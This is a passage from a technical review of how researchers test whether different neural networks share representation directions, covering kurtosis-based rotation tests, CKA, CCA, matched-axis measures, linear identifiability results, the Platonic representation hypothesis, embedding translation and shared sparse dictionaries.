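Step 3 rotates each image's vector differently, which destroys any direction the images have in common but preserves each vector's length. Preserving length matters because unequal lengths alone can produce high kurtosis. Suppose that 99% of vectors come from a round Gaussian cloud and the rest from another that is 30 times as wide. The combined cloud is still round, yet its excess kurtosis is about 240 along every axis. The randomly rotated data would have the same high kurtosis, so the test would correctly find no preferred axes, whereas comparing kurtosis with zero would wrongly suggest that some exist.

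For ImageNet photographs, both measures were far above their values in the rotated data. As expected, the test found no structure in images of random noise (p = 0.62 and 0.81) or in random vectors (p = 0.55 and 0.60). The result for photographs shows that the cloud of embeddings is not round, but its preferred directions are not necessarily concepts, since clusters, curved shapes or systematic errors could also explain the result.

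Zhao and colleagues find the directions by rotating the leading components of the singular value decomposition to maximise the varimax criterion. On whitened data, this amounts to a version of ICA that uses kurtosis, but they do not whiten the data, so the writing directions stay perpendicular, as in PCA. They prove that the rotation recovers the true axes, up to order and sign, if the concept scores are independent and have positive excess kurtosis.

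The rotated components look better in the published examples. The highest-scoring images on one rotated component all showed butterflies feeding, while those on an unrotated component mixed furniture with animals. The team picked this example by hand, but a second rotated component, drawn at random from 50, also looked more coherent than its unrotated counterpart, which mixed screws with knitwear.

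They also used the components to correct a known error in CLIP, which relies partly on the background when it classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38.1%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 components gave 39.0%, and leaving out the components that matched descriptions of backgrounds raised this to 60.7%. On photographs of celebrities, the same procedure had almost no effect (74.9% before the removal and 75.1% after). The comparison does not include removing unrotated components, so it is unclear how much of the gain on birds depends on the rotation.

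## Whether different networks yield the same directions

A direction that appears in several independently trained networks is less likely to be an accident of one training run. The evidence so far is mixed. ICA axes matched across languages and image networks far better than principal axes did, while only the first persona component agreed closely in all three chat models. Agreement between two networks can mean that they place the same inputs close together, that their embeddings contain the same linear information, or that their individual axes coincide.

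### Three measures of agreement

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares similarity structure. The researcher runs the same inputs through networks A and B, centres the embeddings, and computes the inner product of every pair of inputs within each network. This gives two tables, K_A and K_B, and

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖),

where ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. Rotating a network's embeddings leaves their inner products unchanged, so CKA ignores rotations.

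Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) can measure whether two networks, A and B, span the same subspace. It treats each coordinate as a list of scores over the shared inputs. It finds the weighted sum of A's coordinates and the weighted sum of B's that correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average of these correlations is 1 if an invertible matrix turns one network's centred embeddings into the other's. CCA needs far more inputs than dimensions, because with too few inputs the average reaches 1 even for unrelated networks.

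To compare individual axes, *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) pairs the axes of two networks one to one so as to maximize the average correlation between partners. When the networks differ in size, an axis can split its weight among several partners. The simpler method of matching each axis to its most correlated counterpart, even if that counterpart is already matched, makes a network with very many axes look similar to every other network. In one of the paper's examples, two uncorrelated networks both match a third perfectly under this method because the third contains the axes of both.

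Suppose network A stores sentiment s₁ and formality s₂ on separate axes, and the two are uncorrelated with variance 1. One version of network B stores their sum and difference, and another stores formality at three times the strength.

| What network B stores | CKA | Average canonical correlation | Matched-axis correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| s₁ and 3s₂ | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |

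(Matched-axis correlations ignore sign.)

In the first row, the two networks' similarity structures and subspaces match perfectly, but no axis of B follows a single concept. The mismatch can be much worse in higher dimensions. With 64 concepts, a rotation can spread every concept equally over all 64 axes, which lowers the matched-axis correlation to 0.125. In the second row, the axes coincide even though the similarity structures differ.

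A high CKA need not reflect anything the networks learned, either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones.

### Components shared by vision networks

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, scored more than 200,000 principal components of vision networks for how well other networks could predict them. They proceeded as follows:

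1. At each sampled layer, keep only each feature's maximum over the picture, which removes information about position.
2. Run PCA on the layer's activations for 72,128 photographs, and compute the component scores of 872 other photographs.
3. Predict each component's scores from all the sampled layers of another network, using linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Measure the correlation between predicted and actual scores on photographs left out of the fit.
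4. Repeat this with every other network in the set, and take the median correlation as the component's universality.

They also predicted each component from brain scans of eight people who had viewed the same 872 photographs, and called the average correlation that component's brain similarity.

| Networks | Components | Correlation of universality with brain similarity | The same, allowing for component rank |
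|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ResNet-18 networks with different random starts | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 architectures trained on the same task | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 ResNet-50 networks trained on different tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained ResNet-18 networks | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most components of the trained networks had a universality near 0, even when the networks differed only in their random initialization. A small minority scored close to 1, and similar minorities appeared at every depth and across architectures and training tasks. The universal components tended to be the ones that brain activity predicted best. High-variance components usually have high universality, which explains only part of this relationship. Some of the ten highest-variance components of a layer still had low universality.

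The untrained networks have the highest correlation in the table, so a high correlation alone does not indicate learning. Random filters respond in similar ways to the light and dark areas of a photograph, and the brain carries some of that information too. But the level of brain similarity rises steeply among the most universal components of trained networks and stays much lower in untrained ones. In the second-to-last layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal components grouped pictures of people, food, animals and sports. Distances between pictures along these components correlated at 0.37 with distances between their captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal components.

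Chen and Bonner then reduced each network to its ten or five most universal components and compared the distances between pictures in the reduced network with those in the brain. The agreement was at least as strong as with the full network, and slightly stronger on average. A comparison of similarity structure between a network and the brain can therefore depend almost entirely on a handful of dimensions out of thousands.

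Universality measures shared subspaces rather than shared axes, because the regression can combine all of the other network's features. In the first row of the small example, each axis of A would score 1, although neither matches an axis of B. Chen and Bonner also predicted each component from the single best-correlated feature of the other network, and found much the same pattern of high and low scores. But those features were the network's original coordinates, not its principal components, so this check does not show that principal components match across networks. A low score may also reflect a lack of data, because they fitted each regression to only about 700 photographs, too few to find every weak linear relationship among thousands of features.

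Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing axes in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. For each of 162 networks, they used distances between embeddings to compute a table S of the similarities between 22,248 pictures of objects. They approximated S as WWᵀ, where W has no negative entries and each of its 50 columns lists how strongly every picture belongs to one dimension. They then matched the columns one to one between networks and, for each column, averaged the squared cosine similarity with its partners, corrected for chance.

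The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeated runs on a single network typically agreed at 0.84. People who looked at the top pictures found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mostly concerned kinds of object. Architecture, training data, size and accuracy did not explain which networks had more universal dimensions. Unlike in Chen and Bonner's study, the model-specific dimensions mattered as much to a network's similarity structure as the universal ones.

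S depends only on distances, so rotating a network's embeddings would not change these dimensions. The non-negativity constraint determines the axes, much as non-Gaussianity does in ICA. Networks with the same similarity structure would therefore yield the same dimensions if the factorisation has only one solution.

### The coordinates that training happens to produce

A network also has built-in axes, its individual coordinates. According to *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), the first comparison of these across networks, in 2016, found that the units of independently trained image networks spanned common subspaces but did not match one by one. In a later comparison of five GPT-2 models, only 1 to 5% of neurons met the researchers' standard for universality.

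De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested whether coordinates match across language models better than arbitrary axes would (*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, 2026). They ran 627 sentences through 12 models from six families. For each coordinate of one model, they used some of the sentences to find the most correlated coordinate in another model, then measured the pair's correlation on the rest. They then repeated the test after randomly rotating one model's activations.

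The average correlation between the small model Pythia-160M and the others was 0.27 before rotation and 0.25 after. The drop was tiny, but the correlation fell in all 12 pairs. Coordinates also matched human brain responses and linguistic features slightly better than rotated axes did, though a rotation trained to maximise the match did better still. So the coordinates are not quite arbitrary, but they are poor candidates for shared directions.

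The rotated axes are a useful baseline for other methods. Although each is a random mixture of hundreds of coordinates, their matches between models still had a correlation of 0.25 on new sentences, probably because a few strong directions that the models share affect almost every mixture. A correlation of 0.3 between two models' matched components would therefore be weak evidence that the models share those specific axes.

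*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) offers an explanation for the poor match between neurons. A network with more features than dimensions has to mix them, and separately trained networks mix the rarer ones differently. If a shared feature accounts for a fraction p of one neuron's variance and q of another's, and the rest of their activity is unrelated, the neurons correlate at √(pq). If the feature accounts for a quarter of the variance in each, the correlation is only 0.25. Matching therefore works only for features that a neuron represents with little interference.

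### What identical outputs guarantee

Some agreement between networks follows from mathematics. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered models that assign an output y the probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / sum over y′ of exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)),

where f(x) is the embedding of the input and g(y) is a stored vector for the output. This family includes language models such as GPT-2 and most classifiers. Suppose that two such models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), have M-dimensional embeddings and give the same probabilities for every input. Then one matrix relates their embeddings:

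1. For any two outputs a and b, the logarithm of p(a | x)/p(b | x) is (g(a) − g(b))ᵀf(x), because the denominators cancel.
2. The models agree on all probabilities, so (g′(a) − g′(b))ᵀf′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))ᵀf(x).
3. Take M such pairs of outputs, and make the differences between their vectors the columns of matrices L and L′. This gives L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x).
4. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = Af(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the same for every input.

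Step 4 requires at least M + 1 possible outputs with sufficiently varied vectors. The smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 768-number embeddings, so it easily meets this condition. A ResNet-50 classifier with 2,048-number embeddings fails it because it has only 1,000 classes.

The theorem allows A to be any invertible matrix, so two models can behave identically and still have different principal components, as the earlier example of rescaling one coordinate showed. If their components do agree, the reason must be the training process, which may favour matrices close to a rotation. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that PCA, fitted separately to independently trained networks, gave nearly the same arrangement of clusters, so training does sometimes produce this agreement.

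ICA does better because its scores do not change under an invertible linear map. Under the conditions given for word vectors, two models with identical outputs should therefore have the same independent components. Keeping only the leading principal components before ICA weakens this guarantee, because the subspace they span depends on A. The theorem also does not guarantee that each component matches a single concept, since both models could yield the same mixture of two correlated concepts.

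The guarantee covers only the last layer, but most searches for concept directions use middle layers. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences by applying CCA to the leading principal components. They found that the models' last layers were much more alike than three earlier layers. These models differ in embedding size and outputs, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but the result is consistent with it. In small image networks, agreement increased with the amount of training data and the number of hidden units.

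### Nearly identical outputs

Real models never have exactly the same outputs, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that models with close outputs can still have dissimilar representations. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities.

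Rare outputs cause the problem. Suppose that, for a picture of a cat, one model gives "truck" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other gives it 1 in a million. This difference adds less than 0.0005 to the KL divergence, but it changes the logarithm in step 1 by 4.6. The proof requires accurate log-ratios for M pairs of outputs, and most of those outputs may be very unlikely for a given input.

To exploit this, Nielsen and colleagues constructed two models whose embeddings form the same clusters in a different arrangement. They then increased the length of the output vectors g(y) from 3 to 18, which made both models more certain of the same answers. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the embeddings never exceeded 0.001. Neither PCA nor ICA can be expected to find matching components in such a pair, because no linear map relates the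 two embeddings.

Training can also produce networks with similar losses but different embeddings. Two networks that differed only in their random initialization learned to sort small photographs into ten classes using two-dimensional embeddings. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but trucks lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in the other, and the average canonical correlation between the embeddings was only 0.55. This example supports a weaker claim than the theorem because the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, which is not small. Two dimensions is also unusually few for ten classes.

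A stricter distance between two models' outputs does guarantee similar embeddings when it is small enough. It compares how log-probabilities vary across inputs and outputs, so it doesn't neglect rare outputs. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the models' M-dimensional embeddings is at most 2Mε on a scale from 0 to 1. For 768 dimensions, this bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065, though embeddings may be similar at much larger distances. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had closer outputs by this measure and more similar embeddings.

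### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks trained with different data, objectives and types of input converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Part of their evidence was that better language models are closer to vision models in which captioned pictures they represent as similar. They measured this with CKA and by counting how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models.

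*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models get higher similarity scores even by chance. CKA between unrelated embeddings rises with the number of dimensions d relative to the number of inputs n. If all dimensions are independent and have equal variance, it is roughly d/(n + d), or 0.8 for 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 inputs. Reporting only the best match between layers also favors deeper models, because they have more pairs of layers to choose from.

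To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture, recomputed the best score each time, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

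Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the maximum over layers can remove a real trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, either middle or final, the corrected CKA still increased with language model size. They regard convergence of distances as an open question. They also examine the finding in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs. An input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger set, so the test compares finer detail, which explains at least part of the collapse.

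None of these measures can detect a rotation, so even complete convergence by any of them would not show that networks share coordinates. Convergence still matters for PCA and ICA. If two networks agree on all distances up to a common scale, their centred embeddings differ only by that scale and a rotation or reflection. Both methods would then return the same components for the two networks, provided that each method has a unique solution.

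Agreement about neighbours guarantees much less. For example, one network might place evenly spaced temperatures along a straight line and another along a half-circle. Every temperature has the same nearest neighbours in both networks, and even the order of all the distances is the same. Yet PCA finds one component in the first network and two in the second. The extra component holds about 16% of the variance and separates moderate temperatures from both extremes. If networks share only neighbourhoods, their components could fail to match because the networks represent the same property along curves of different shapes.

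### Translating embeddings to reuse a decoder

A decoder trained for one network's embeddings works on another's only if those embeddings are first translated. With paired embeddings of the same inputs, a researcher can fit a matrix or a small network to do this. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate between text encoders without any pairs. An adapter for each encoder and a shared network map embeddings into a common space, and a second set of adapters maps them from there into each encoder's space. Training favors translations that resemble real embeddings from the target encoder and that recover the original embedding when translated back.

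When vec2vec translated embeddings from the encoder Granite into the space of another encoder, GTR, the translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to the true GTR embeddings. For 99% of texts, the true embedding was the candidate closest to the translation. With GTE as the target, the figures were 0.87 and 95%. A baseline that matched the two sets of embeddings by optimal transport reached a cosine of 0.85 for GTE but found the right text almost 0% of the time. A high cosine is therefore weak evidence of a correct translation when all of an encoder's embeddings point in broadly similar directions.

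Finding the right text also requires little detail. The average rank of about 4,100 for untranslated embeddings suggests roughly 8,000 candidates, and 13 bits are enough to pick one of them. A decoder needs much more information to reproduce the text. The researchers did show that translated embeddings reveal attributes of the original documents, so partial decoding across models is possible, but this doesn't show that a traversal would survive translation.

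With a cosine of 0.80, the part of the translated embedding perpendicular to the true one is 60% as long as the whole translated embedding. This error could easily be larger than one step of a traversal. Translating both the original and the edited embedding and comparing the decoded results would cancel whatever part of the error they share. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations, which map a writing direction to one fixed direction in the second space, whereas with a nonlinear translator the resulting direction may depend on the starting point.

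### Dictionaries that models can share

SAEs are hard to compare between models because their dictionaries vary even when trained on the same model, depending on the random seed and, as *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes, on their size. When a feature found in one model has no match in another, the cause may therefore be the SAEs rather than the language models. One remedy is to train a single dictionary for several models, as *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* does for vision networks.

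*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses adapters to map the activations of different language models into a shared space, then trains one SAE there. The SAE left 13 to 15% of the variance unexplained for the four models used in training, and 11% for a fifth model, OLMo, that was not used in training. These figures describe the shared space, so they exclude anything lost when the adapters map activations into it. For the typical feature among 590 examined, 57% of the inputs that activated it most in either of two models did so in both.

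*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) builds its dictionary from actual activations instead of learned directions, and labels each one with the prompt and token that produced it. To reconstruct a new activation, the method repeatedly picks the dictionary vector that best fits what remains and subtracts its contribution. If the final error exceeds a threshold, it adds the new activation to the dictionary. Because the vectors of two models can't be compared directly, the researchers measure similarity by how many labels the models' dictionaries share.

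Building such a dictionary takes about 1% as long as training an SAE, which made it feasible for Llama 3.1 405B. On Pythia models, the reconstructions were about as good as an SAE's or slightly worse. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* reports that its method did better on a benchmark of representation similarity than CKA and than CCA applied to principal components.

This is good evidence for ITDA as a measure of overall similarity, but two models can share an entry without sharing a concept direction. A shared entry shows only that both models' activations for a token were hard to build from the entries already present. Those activations may combine topic, grammar and position, and the two models could represent these properties along quite different directions. A dictionary's entries also depend on the order of the texts, because an activation added early can make a similar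 one unnecessary later, so a fair comparison has to give both models the same texts in the same order.
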